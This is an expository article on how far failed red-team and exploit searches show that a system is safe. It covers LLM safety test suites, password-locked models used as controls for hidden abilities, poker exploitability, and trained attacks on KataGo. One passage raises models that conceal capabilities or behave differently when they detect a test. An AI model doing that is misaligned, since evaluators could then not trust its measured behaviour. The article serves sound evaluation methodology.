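| Success against unacceptable models (q1) | Success against acceptable models (q0) | Odds multiplied by | Bits from one clean trial |
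|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

A tester who reports only the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed against weak models, would report 90% in all three cases. But a failure of the procedure in the bottom row provides no evidence, because that procedure succeeds just as often against models that are fine. The procedure in the middle row would have to fail six times to provide as much evidence as one failure of the procedure in the top row.

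An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the model's last response, has run one trial, which Kaur calls a campaign. Counting each prompt as a trial would turn 3.17 bits into 317. A second trial means starting again with another operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Likewise, one training run of an exploiter is a single trial, even if it includes millions of games.

### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

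Kaur applies the formula to eight test sets that developers use to check language models for safety. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 prompts, and the largest, in the version Kaur used, has 2,100. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. The table gives the probability that a model with the stated rate of harmful responses produces none when tested.

| True rate of harmful responses | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
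|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Kaur wants the probability that a suite misses an existing exploit to be below 5%. If the exploit occurs at a rate of 1 in 100 prompts, a suite needs at least 299 prompts to meet that threshold, and seven of the eight suites have enough. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, a suite needs at least 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight has that many.

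The calculation is a limited audit because it distinguishes the suites only by their number of prompts and uses harm rates that Kaur assumed. XSTest is not designed to elicit harm, since its 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much, and another suite is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur notes both facts but includes these suites because developers cite all eight to support the same kind of claim.

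The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, but many suites generate theirs from a few templates. Under Kaur's approximate correction, 520 prompts in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Suites built this way therefore provide weaker evidence than the table shows.

### Does the factor of two matter?

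Kaur's figures for how far a clean run should shift belief need a second assumption, that an unacceptable model does harm exactly twice as often as an acceptable one. Kaur chose this ratio because safety reports most often claim to have halved a harm rate. It is easy to vary. In this table, the unacceptable model responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 100:

| Harm rate of the acceptable model | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | Cut in the odds from 520 clean prompts |
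|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 186-fold |
| 0.1% | 255 | 111-fold |
| 0.5% (Kaur's assumption) | 458 | 14-fold |
| 0.9% | 2,281 | 1.7-fold |

Widening the gap, even to the point where acceptable models never do any harm, would only halve the number of prompts needed. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses, a tenfold cut would take about 230,000 clean prompts instead of 460,000, still far more than any of the eight suites contains. Kaur's conclusion about rare harms therefore does not depend on the factor of two. Narrowing the gap can raise the number much more, so a suite that separates a bad model from a good one can be useless for separating two similar models.

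One of Kaur's other results does depend on the assumption. Kaur reports that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful response. But an unacceptable model would produce about five harmful responses in 520 prompts and an acceptable one about two or three, so a single one is also evidence that the model is acceptable. Kaur notes this in the body of the paper, but the abstract describes the clean run as "outweighing a single reproduced failure", which suggests that evidence of safety outweighed evidence of danger.

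If a model is acceptable only when it never produces the harm, one genuine harmful response shows that it is unacceptable, however many clean responses it gives. Similarly, if the claim is that exploiting a game-playing agent takes resources of at least B, one exploiter that wins reliably and took less than B refutes it, regardless of how earlier exploiters performed.

### Measuring detection power with a positive control

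A positive control is a target with a known weakness. Testers attack it with the same procedure they use on the real target, and the share of attacks that succeed is an estimate of d (q1 in Kaur's notation). Kaur finds that AI laboratories routinely build such targets but almost never report the success rate.

The sonar used to look for Flight 447 picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed. This served as a control, so Stone and colleagues could be fairly confident in a detection power of 0.9. No comparable check could confirm that the beacons were transmitting.

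Testers can also plant the weaknesses themselves. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports a test of an automated procedure that checks whether solutions are correct. The researchers planted 61 defects of six kinds, each designed to get a false claim past the checks, and the procedure caught 47. That suggests a detection power of 77%, but the procedure caught all 44 defects of two kinds and only 3 of the 17 defects of the other four. After the researchers fixed the checks, the procedure caught every planted defect, but those defects had guided the repairs, so they are a poor test of whether it would catch new ones.

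For language models, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) built controls with a hidden ability. Each model performs a task well only when the prompt contains a password. Testers who try to bring out the ability without the password know that it exists. The paper lists several ways in which real hidden abilities could be harder to bring out. The ability in a locked model may be easier to reach because its makers trained the model directly to show it when given the password. A real model may also never produce the behaviour that a tester is trying to reinforce. Kaur adds that a model might behave differently when it detects a test. In each case, the success rate on the control would overestimate the testers' chance of success on the real target.

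For Go, the obvious control is an older version of KataGo that somebody has already beaten. But any weaknesses left in a patched version are probably harder to find than the one the patch removed, so a search could succeed on the old version and still miss them.

A control also needs enough attempts to estimate the procedure's detection power precisely. If the procedure beats the control in 9 runs out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its power runs from 56% to nearly 100%. If the probability of an exploit was 0.8 before the search, a failure against the real target lowers it to 0.29 if the power is 90%, but only to 0.64 if the power is 56%.

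### What a report of a failed search should state

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for language-model tests, including the unit of trial, the exact counts, and both q1 and q0. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. A report on a failed exploiter can be shorter, but readers cannot estimate d without these six things:

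- The attack budget, in compute and in games, ideally next to what it cost to train the target agent. Budgets can change which agent looks safer. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested agents for a seven-player board game, and two of its training methods produced agents that looked less exploitable than their starting point when the exploiters were cheap. Against the best exploiters that the researchers found, the difference was no longer clear.

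- The number of restarts, and what differed between them. Three independent failures of the same procedure are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a procedure that succeeds 63% of the time. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of large groups of agents, trained three exploiters with three different methods and 50,000 practice runs each. It took the best result and described it as a lower bound. Using different methods makes a common blind spot less likely.

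- The starting point. An exploiter can begin with a random network, an old exploiter or a copy of the target agent's own network, and each makes some strategies easier to reach than others. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) attacked its agents in two ways, one of which started from the target agent's own networks while the other treated the target as a black box.

- The access that the exploiter had, and whether it attacked the real target. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) found it too expensive to train an exploiter against its agent, SearchBot, so it attacked a copy trained to imitate SearchBot. The exploiter scored at least 42% against the copy, where an even share among seven players is 14.3%. The paper expects SearchBot itself to be harder to exploit, but the experiment did not measure this.

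- The learning curve. If the exploiter was still improving when training stopped, the budget was too small. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the exploiter may have run out of weaknesses to find or may be stuck on a mediocre strategy, as Tseng and colleagues believe happened to three of theirs.

- The positive control, with the number of attempts and successes, the kind of weakness it had, and any reason to think that the real target's weaknesses would be harder to find. If there was no control, the report should state that too, and give the authors' own estimate of d with their reasons for it.

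## Checks in games where the true answer can be computed

In a game small enough to solve, a tester can compute how much a best response would win against the target agent and see how much of that the search recovered. If a best response would win 2 points per game and a trained exploiter wins 1.5, the search has recovered 75% of the agent's exploitability. If the exploiter breaks even or loses, the search has produced a null result, and the tester knows that it missed an exploit that wins 2 points per game.

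### Learned exploiters in small games

*Approximate Exploitability* reports this comparison for its own method, which combines a trained network with search. In an earlier version from 2020, the exploiters recovered about 85% to 100% of the true exploitability in Leduc poker and in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. The published version covers more games, and against players that choose moves at random, its exploiters recovered 95% to 100% in Leduc, Goofspiel, Connect 4 and small versions of Scotland Yard, a board game about hunting a hidden fugitive.

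A random player is an easy target, so Timbers and colleagues also made stronger ones. They ran CFR+, an algorithm that approaches perfect play over many iterations, for only ten iterations, which produces a sensible but flawed strategy. Against seven such targets, the exploiters recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true exploitability.

Strong play that doesn't try to exploit an agent is a much worse measure of its weakness. In Leduc, Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly perfect player against an agent with a NashConv of 4.78. NashConv is the sum of what best responses would win in the two seats, so a best response would average half of that, or 2.39 per game. The nearly perfect player won an average of 0.72, so judging the agent's weakness by those winnings would give only 30% of its true size.

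### A learned exploiter and a hand-built one

For larger poker games, researchers often use a method called local best response, which involves no training. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, describe how it plays a hand:

1. At the start, it treats every pair of cards that the target agent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the target agent, it looks up how often the agent would act that way with each pair, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
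3. On its own turn, it considers folding, calling and a fixed list of bets. For each bet, it works out how often the target agent would fold and how often it would itself win the hand otherwise, assuming that nobody bets again.
4. It takes the option with the highest expected winnings.

Local best response requires the target agent's action probabilities for every possible hand, but it has no access to the cards the agent actually holds. It plays legal poker, so its average winnings, like any other exploiter's, are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

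*Approximate Exploitability* compares the two methods in limit hold'em. The figures are totals for both seats, in milliblinds. A milliblind is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

| Target agent | Exact best response | Learned exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 (100%) |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 (97%) | 2,310 (99%) |
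| Plays at random | 8,800 | 7,960 (90%) | 5,690 (65%) |

Local best response recovers 99% of the available winnings from the player that always calls because its assumption that nobody will bet again is exactly true of that player. A random player often raises or folds later in the hand, so the same assumption makes local best response miss a third of the available winnings. A tester who had tried it only on the calling player would have expected it to do equally well against everybody.

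The learned exploiter's recovery rates changed considerably between versions of the paper. In the 2020 version, it recovered 69% from the player that always calls and 99% from the random player, while the figures for local best response were the same as in the table. So a recovery rate describes one implementation and its training, and another version of the same method may do much better or worse. The published rates may also overstate how well the method works. Timbers and colleagues write that tests on these simple players were particularly helpful in developing the method, so they measured it on some of the same players they had used to improve it.

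### A null result against a player who always calls

Lisý and Bowling also tried local best response in no-limit hold'em. Here too, the best response to a player who always calls is easy to work out. The opponent waits until all the cards are on the table, then bets everything if they are more likely than not to be ahead. They bet in half the hands and win three quarters of those bets, so their average gain is 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4), a quarter of their starting chips. Each player starts with 200 big blinds, so the calling player's exploitability is about 50 big blinds per hand.

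How much of this local best response wins depends on which actions the tester allows:

| Actions allowed to local best response | Winnings per hand, in big blinds |
|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 0 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, in any of the four rounds | 34 |
| The same bets, in the last two rounds only | 49 |
| Bets in the last round only | 50 |

The first row is a null result against one of the worst strategies in poker. If neither player ever bets, the cards alone decide each hand, and neither player comes out ahead on average.

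Local best response recovers only about two-thirds of the true figure when it is allowed to bet in every round. It bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%, and it often loses once the later cards are dealt. It does better when the tester stops it from betting early. Lisý and Bowling could compare the result of each setting with the true figure because their opponent was so simple, but a tester facing a strong program can't make that comparison.

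The learned exploiter needed no such restriction. It won 49.7 big blinds per hand from the calling player. Against a player that calls half the time and otherwise raises, it won 47.9, while the best setting that Lisý and Bowling had reported won 24.4. Its worst result against the simple poker players was in no-limit hold'em against one that always raises, where it reached at least 77% of the true exploitability. All of these checks turned up an exploit.

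### Exact answers for strong limit programs

The agents discussed so far play at a beginner's level or worse. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), Johanson, Waugh and colleagues found a way to compute exact best responses to serious limit hold'em programs. The game has 9.17 × 10^17 states, so a computer that examined three billion a second would need about ten years to visit them all.

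The researchers sped up the calculation mainly by using the fact that the target agent cannot see its opponent's cards, so it behaves the same whichever of the 1,326 possible pairs the opponent holds. At each point in the public events of the game (the bets and the face-up cards), the program can look up the target agent's probabilities once and use them for every pair the best responder might have. The researchers estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times faster. Treating equivalent suits as the same shrank the tree by a further factor of 21.5. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent pieces, which take 76 processor-days in total, or just over a day on 72 processors. The result is exact up to rounding.

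Johanson and colleagues ran the calculation on seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with the programmers' cooperation. Rockhopper had finished first in that competition.

| Program | Average result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (first version) | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (second version) | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
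| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

*Milliblinds per hand, averaged over the two seats.*

None of the other six programs won anything from Rockhopper, but a best response to it would have won 300 milliblinds per hand. For comparison, folding every hand loses 750, and a professional aims to win about 50. PULPO lost only 9 per hand to Rockhopper and won another event in the same competition, but its exploitability was nearly three times that of the better Hyperborean program. None of these programs had been built to exploit Rockhopper.

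Polaris, which beat professional players in 2008, was exploitable too. It switched between five strategies, and Johanson and colleagues found that the strategies' exploitability ranged from 227 to 264.

They doubted that any real opponent could win even 135 per hand from the best Hyperborean without knowing its complete strategy in advance. Exploitability measures what an opponent with that knowledge would win, and an attacker who can only play hands and watch the results may win much less. Exploitability is therefore a fair standard for a program that anybody can download, but a harsh one if the strategy stays secret.

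The same calculation revealed a flaw in how developers measured progress. They had trained most of these programs to be less exploitable in a simplified game that grouped similar hands together. Johanson and colleagues followed two programs through training and found that exploitability in the simplified game kept falling, while exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then crept upwards. An exploiter that grouped hands in the same way as its target would have won less and less as training went on, making the target look increasingly robust even after its exploitability in the full game had begun to rise.

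They also found that a Polaris strategy trained as if wins paid 7% extra was slightly less exploitable in real poker than one trained on the true payoffs (227 against 235). They suspected that the false payoffs happened to mask some of the errors caused by grouping hands, and recommended further study.

Once researchers could compute exploitability, they could keep reducing it. In 2015, a program called Cepheus brought it so close to zero that *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the game as "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved when somebody has a strategy that earns at least the game's value from the opening position, whatever the opponent does. The paper says "essentially" because the strategy is still slightly exploitable. The computation took more than 900 processor-years, and the strategy fills 11 terabytes.

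The Cepheus computation proved what poker players had long believed, that the dealer has an advantage in this game. If a dealer's strategy makes a profit even against the best response to it, it makes a profit against every opponent, so the game must favour the dealer. This proof needs an upper limit on how much the strategy can be exploited, which a failed search cannot provide.

### No-limit programs and DeepStack

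No-limit hold'em is far too large for this calculation, so nobody knew how exploitable its best programs were until Lisý and Bowling tested them with local best response. They tested two versions of Hyperborean, as well as Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in the 2016 competition. They also tested a large program, called "full cards" in the table below, that distinguishes every hand but plans for only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all in.

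| Actions allowed to local best response | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, in any round | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, in any round | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

*Winnings of local best response in milliblinds per hand. Margins of error are between 37 and 152.*

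In its best setting, local best response won more than 3,000 milliblinds per hand from every competition program, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. The top three programs in the 2016 competition had beaten one another by fewer than 24 milliblinds per hand. Most of the winnings came from bet sizes the programs had planned for, so Lisý and Bowling concluded that the programs' main fault was how they grouped similar hands.

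Giving local best response more betting options did not always increase its winnings. Against Slumbot, it won 763 with 56 bet sizes available in every round, but 4,020 with only two kinds of bet, available only in the last two rounds. A tester who had stopped at the first figure would have reported a weakness less than a fifth the size of the one the second test found.

Searches against the full-cards program failed in two different ways. Local best response lost 536 per hand when limited to the four actions that the program had planned for. The game with only those actions is small enough for an exact calculation, and a true best response wins 90. The search fell 626 short because it looked only one action ahead and so played badly. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2,403. The program has to treat an unfamiliar bet as one of the sizes it knows, and local best response exploits the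 resulting mistakes. Even with a short list of bets, from the smallest allowed to eight times the pot, plus all in, local best response won 1,849. The earlier searches could not have found this weakness because their lists contained none of the bets that expose it.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a no-limit program built to avoid both faults. The program doesn't store a complete strategy. Each time it acts, it computes a new one from the actual cards and bets, using a neural network to estimate what will happen more than a few actions ahead. It never has to round an opponent's bet to a familiar size. Local best response, which had beaten four other programs by more than 3,000 milliblinds per hand, failed to exploit it.

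From this, Moravčík and colleagues claimed that DeepStack's strategies are "substantially more difficult to exploit" than those of programs that solve a simplified game. The four programs that local best response beat served as positive controls in the same game. They are better controls than players that always call, because they were among the strongest programs of their time. But four successes out of four are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a detection power of only 47%. The controls also all solved a simplified game, so they show only that local best response can find flaws that come from simplifying the game. Local best response lost to the full-cards program, although a better exploiter using the same four actions would have won. DeepStack could have a similar weakness that takes several rounds of planning to exploit.

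DeepStack also comes with a theorem that does give an upper limit. If the network's estimates are always within ε of the truth and each new calculation runs for T rounds, exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. In theory, a good enough network and enough computing time could push exploitability as low as anyone liked. To act within seconds, however, DeepStack considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all in. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut voids the guarantee. For the program that actually played, the evidence that it is hard to exploit comes from the failed search, along with its results at the table.

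### Why success on easy targets may not carry over

Slumbot is a rare case where a search that does well against simple players can also be tested against a strong program. In no-limit hold'em, the learned exploiter in *Approximate Exploitability* recovered at least 77% from every simple player, and 99% from the one that always calls, but it won only 1,259 milliblinds per hand from Slumbot. Local best response had won 4,020, so the learned exploiter recovered less than a third of a weakness that other researchers had already demonstrated. The two targets may have differed a little, because Timbers and colleagues attacked a reconstruction of Slumbot made with help from its author. They also point out that local best response reached its higher figure only with restrictions chosen by people who know poker.

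One reason for the drop is that a simple player makes the same mistake in every hand. An exploiter that bets at random against a player who always calls soon learns that big bets with good cards make money. Slumbot plays sensibly in most situations, and its errors depend on particular cards and sequences of bets, so an exploiter learns much less from each hand.

The percentage of available winnings that a search recovers doesn't show how much it missed in absolute terms. Against the random player in limit hold'em, the learned exploiter recovered 90% but missed 840 milliblinds over the two seats, or 420 per hand. Hyperborean, a better player, had an exploitability of only 135 per hand, so a search that fell 420 short against it would lose 285 per hand and look like a complete failure. The shortfall varies from target to target. Against the player that always calls, it was only 30, and a search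 that fell 30 short against Hyperborean would still win about 105 per hand. A high recovery rate against a very weak player doesn't show how large the shortfall would be against a stronger one. Timbers and colleagues found the same problem in small games, where a tiny shortfall becomes a large percentage as the target agent approaches perfect play.

The size of the game matters too. In Leduc, an exploiter can meet the important situations many times during training. In Go, it will never see most positions, so its network has to generalise from those it has seen. In the published check for Go, the exploiter beat a random player every time, which is little evidence of how it would do against a program that plays well.

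Better tests would use stronger target agents whose exploitability is known. The programs that Rudolph and colleagues released in 2025 compute exploitability exactly for games with millions of information states. A tester could train a neural-network agent on one of those games, attack it with a learned exploiter, and compare the result with the exact value within minutes of the attack finishing. Those games are much larger than Leduc, and the agents would have the kind of flaws that training leaves behind, but Go is still more than 160 orders of magnitude larger.

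In the largest games, the best substitute is a strong program with a proven weakness, and those are hard to get. Lisý and Bowling asked the teams behind the top three programs of 2016 for help, but only two could provide it in time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) say in *OpenHoldem* that almost none of the strong no-limit programs are public, and they released four of their own for other researchers to test against. Researchers can try a new search method on programs like these before trusting its failure to find an exploit in a stronger one. On Slumbot, the figure to match is about 4,000 milliblinds per hand.

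## Trained attacks on Go and chess programs

In Go, a failed search for an exploit can't be checked against an exact answer. The best available check is a later search that succeeds, because it proves that the earlier one missed something. This happened repeatedly with KataGo between 2022 and 2024. Its developer or outside researchers would fix a known weakness, and the exploiter that had used it would stop winning. Each time, researchers then trained another exploiter that won often.

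### The passing exploit and its patch

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then usually agree on which stones could not have survived and remove them before counting territory. Wang and colleagues used a ruleset written for computers that skips this step, and KataGo had trained on the same rules. Under these rules, a player scores nothing for an area that still contains enemy stones.

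Their first exploiter took advantage of this. It secured one corner of the board and left stones scattered in the territory that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, the exploiter passed too, and the exploiter's corner was enough to win. The exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, though human amateurs beat the exploiter. Without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. The exploiter's training took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100), or 0.13% of what the researchers estimate KataGo's own training took.

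The researchers patched KataGo with a rule that stops it from passing while a pass could still change the result. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one. The patched version also won all 1,000 games against the passing exploiter.

### The cyclic exploit

Running the same training method against the patched program produced an exploiter that wins in a completely different way. The exploiter gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring around a small group of the exploiter's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic exploit. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can stop it practically every time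 by capturing the small inner group first.

When KataGo used 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the cyclic exploiter won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version and 95.7% of 1,052 against the patched one. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the exploiter took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, while Tseng and colleagues, who have a higher estimate for KataGo's training, estimate 10%.

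The cyclic weakness existed before the patch, but the first search never found it because the passing trick led to wins much sooner. A search can therefore miss one weakness because it finds another first, and the patched program's 1,000 wins were evidence only about the passing weakness, which was the easiest to find.

The cyclic exploiter took about a hundred times as much compute to train as the passing exploiter. It could first beat KataGo playing without search after 164 GPU-days of training, eight times the total for the passing attack. A tester who had trained against the patched program for 20 GPU-days, which had been enough for the passing attack, would probably have reported finding no exploit. At 164 GPU-days, the exploiter was not yet using the cyclic method. Tseng and colleagues describe a few hundred GPU-days with little progress before it abruptly found a strategy that worked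 against KataGo with search.

Wang and colleagues also tested the finished exploiter against two other superhuman Go programs, which it had never trained against. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Win rates this low prove nothing under the inequality for exploitability. But the exploiter loses to amateurs, so even a few wins against a superhuman program suggest that the program has a similar blind spot. People who copied the method by hand later confirmed this for both programs.

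A failed transfer between versions of KataGo is harder to interpret. Exploiters that beat a very early version did poorly against later ones, and the final exploiter did poorly against that early version. Wang and colleagues concluded that KataGo has different weaknesses at different stages of training.

### KataGo's retraining from 2022 to 2024

In December 2022, David Wu, who created KataGo, changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions in which the cyclic exploit was under way. The original exploiter won less and less often, until it lost all 50 games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits, the null result described earlier. Even without search, that network lost only 119 of 2,050 games to the exploiter.

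Wang and colleagues needed another 1,155 GPU-days of training, about half the original amount, to bring the exploiter's win rate back to 47% at 4,096 visits. It also won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the exploiter now built the ring in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. KataGo had practised defending against the attack, but moving the ring was enough to get past much of the defence.

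Tseng and colleagues then attacked the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, which had had a full year of this practice. They trained the latest cyclic exploiter for another 1,098 GPU-days, regularly switching to newer KataGo releases as its opponent. The exploiter won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 27% when it used 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and the researchers suspect that KataGo's retraining had left the exploiter fewer ways to win.

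They also attacked the same network starting from the early exploiter, which predates the cyclic method, hoping to find something new. They found what they call the gift attack, in which KataGo plays a pointless move that lets the exploiter capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, and the exploiter has arranged the board so that the recapture would do this. As a result, one of the exploiter's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule makes illegal. The gift exploiter won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it did much worse when KataGo searched more.

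Training the gift attack could easily have ended in a null result. When the researchers doubled the target's search from 4 to 8 visits, the exploiter's win rate collapsed and the exploiter barely improved, so they raised the search one visit at a time. At around 700 GPU-days, the win rate collapsed again when they went from 128 to 256 visits, and it recovered only after they went back to 128. Somebody following a fixed schedule might have given up at either point and reported that KataGo was robust.

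The same run also nearly produced a false alarm. The exploiter learned to drag games out to the move limit that the researchers had set for training, where the program declares a winner from the unfinished board. An exploiter could win this way from positions that it would lose if the game continued. The researchers began to count games that reached the limit as losses, which cut their share from 59% to 22%, and then penalized them more than ordinary losses, which cut it to zero. So even in Go, a shortcut in training can make an exploiter look more successful than it is.

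In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new exploiters to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic exploiter's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift exploiter won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 exploiter against the May network for just 293 GPU-days. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, using a longer and larger ring than before. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped, because games against a target searching that much had come to take a lot of compute.

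Tseng and colleagues also tried this exploiter on the older December network. It won 35% of games at 65,536 visits, while the exploiter that had trained specifically against that network for almost four times as long won 27%. They guess that the longer run had happened to find a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. Training time is a poor guide to how close a search came to finding the best response.

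### A different kind of network

Wu had suggested that the cyclic weakness might come from KataGo's convolutional neural network. Such a network builds its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails for very large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program, only on its own games, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

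The original cyclic exploiter, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The convolutional design was therefore not the cause of the weakness, although the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never reach positions that expose its mistakes.

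Training this exploiter took 467% as much compute as training the target, because the target had trained relatively briefly and the total includes the compute used to train the original exploiter. With that much compute, an attacker could probably have trained a stronger Go program instead. The exploit still shows a weakness in the target, and not merely an opponent's advantage in compute, because the target makes a blunder that an amateur would avoid.

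### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A patch against one exploiter did not stop the next one, so Tseng and colleagues tried repeating the process until, they hoped, it ran out of attacks. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic exploiter. Each round had two steps:

1. Train the target agent further, with 18% of its games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that exploiter levels off.
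2. Freeze the target and train the exploiter further against it, until it either wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its budget.

As before, the researchers increased the target's visits as the exploiter improved, so the highest visit count reached in each search for an exploit shows roughly how far that search got.

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most visits the exploiter trained against |
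|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The defence worked against every exploiter used in its training. Each new target quickly learned to beat the previous exploiter in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and the final target beat all eight earlier exploiters.

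Exploiters 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own targets when those targets used 16 visits or more. Someone who had stopped after round 5, 6 or 8 could have concluded that the defence had finally worked, and a record of several successful attacks followed by a long, compute-intensive failure would have supported that conclusion.

But exploiter 9 won 59% of games against the final target at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, and it also beat every earlier target at 4,096 visits. Targets 5, 6 and 8 therefore had an exploitable weakness all along. Tseng and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to find it to training that got stuck.

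The evidence that these targets were no harder to exploit than the others is weaker. Exploiter 9 improved faster than exploiters 5, 6 and 8 had, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that those three targets may have needed longer training to beat. Exploiter 9 started from exploiter 8, which had started from exploiter 7, and so on back to the original, so it had a total of 7,337 GPU-days of training. Its success proves that target 5 had a weakness, but not that anyone could have found it with the 862 GPU-days spent on exploiter 5.

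Exploiters 6 and 8 also had short runs. By then, the researchers no longer expected to reach high visit counts, so they planned to give each exploiter about 250 million training steps. They had meant to stop exploiter 7 at 200 million, but let it continue because its win rate began to climb noticeably faster at 190 million. Exploiters 6 and 8 stopped at about 230 million, and nobody knows whether their win rates would also have started to climb faster with more training.

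### Two fresh exploiters against the final agent

A real attacker wouldn't have exploiters 1 to 8 to start from, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more exploiters against the final target without using any of the intermediate versions. They started one from the early exploiter that predates the cyclic method and the other from the finished cyclic exploiter.

Both found new versions of the cyclic attack and beat the target at 512 visits, with win rates of 81% and 91%. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%, and both runs levelled off despite further training. Exploiter 9, however, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits against the same frozen target, even though it had never trained against more than 512. Without that result, the other two attacks would have suggested that the target is vulnerable when it searches a little and robust when it searches a lot.

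It is unclear why some exploiters keep working against a target that searches more and others don't. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the amount of training may matter, or that the starting point may steer training towards one strategy or another. Neither explanation fits every case. The large-ring exploiter that beat the May 2024 KataGo and the second of these fresh exploiters both began from a late cyclic exploiter and trained on a similarly simple schedule, but only the large-ring exploiter held up at high visits.

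A levelled-off learning curve is also weak evidence that further training would fail to find an exploit. The original cyclic exploiter made almost no progress for a few hundred GPU-days before its sudden breakthrough. Tseng and colleagues write that the first fresh exploiter's curve is equally consistent with a permanent plateau and with a breakthrough that hadn't come yet.

### A rough miss rate

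Rounds 1 to 9 give something that is rare in this field, a set of searches against strong targets that all had a weakness. Three of the nine missed it, so the procedure's detection power was about two thirds. Someone who was 80% sure that a similar new agent had an exploit, and then saw this procedure fail once, should still think it 57% likely:

0.8 × 1/3 / (0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2) ≈ 0.57

This number is rough, partly because it comes from only nine searches. The 95% confidence interval for a miss rate of 3 in 9 is about 7% to 70%, so the probability after a failed search could be from 0.23 to 0.74.

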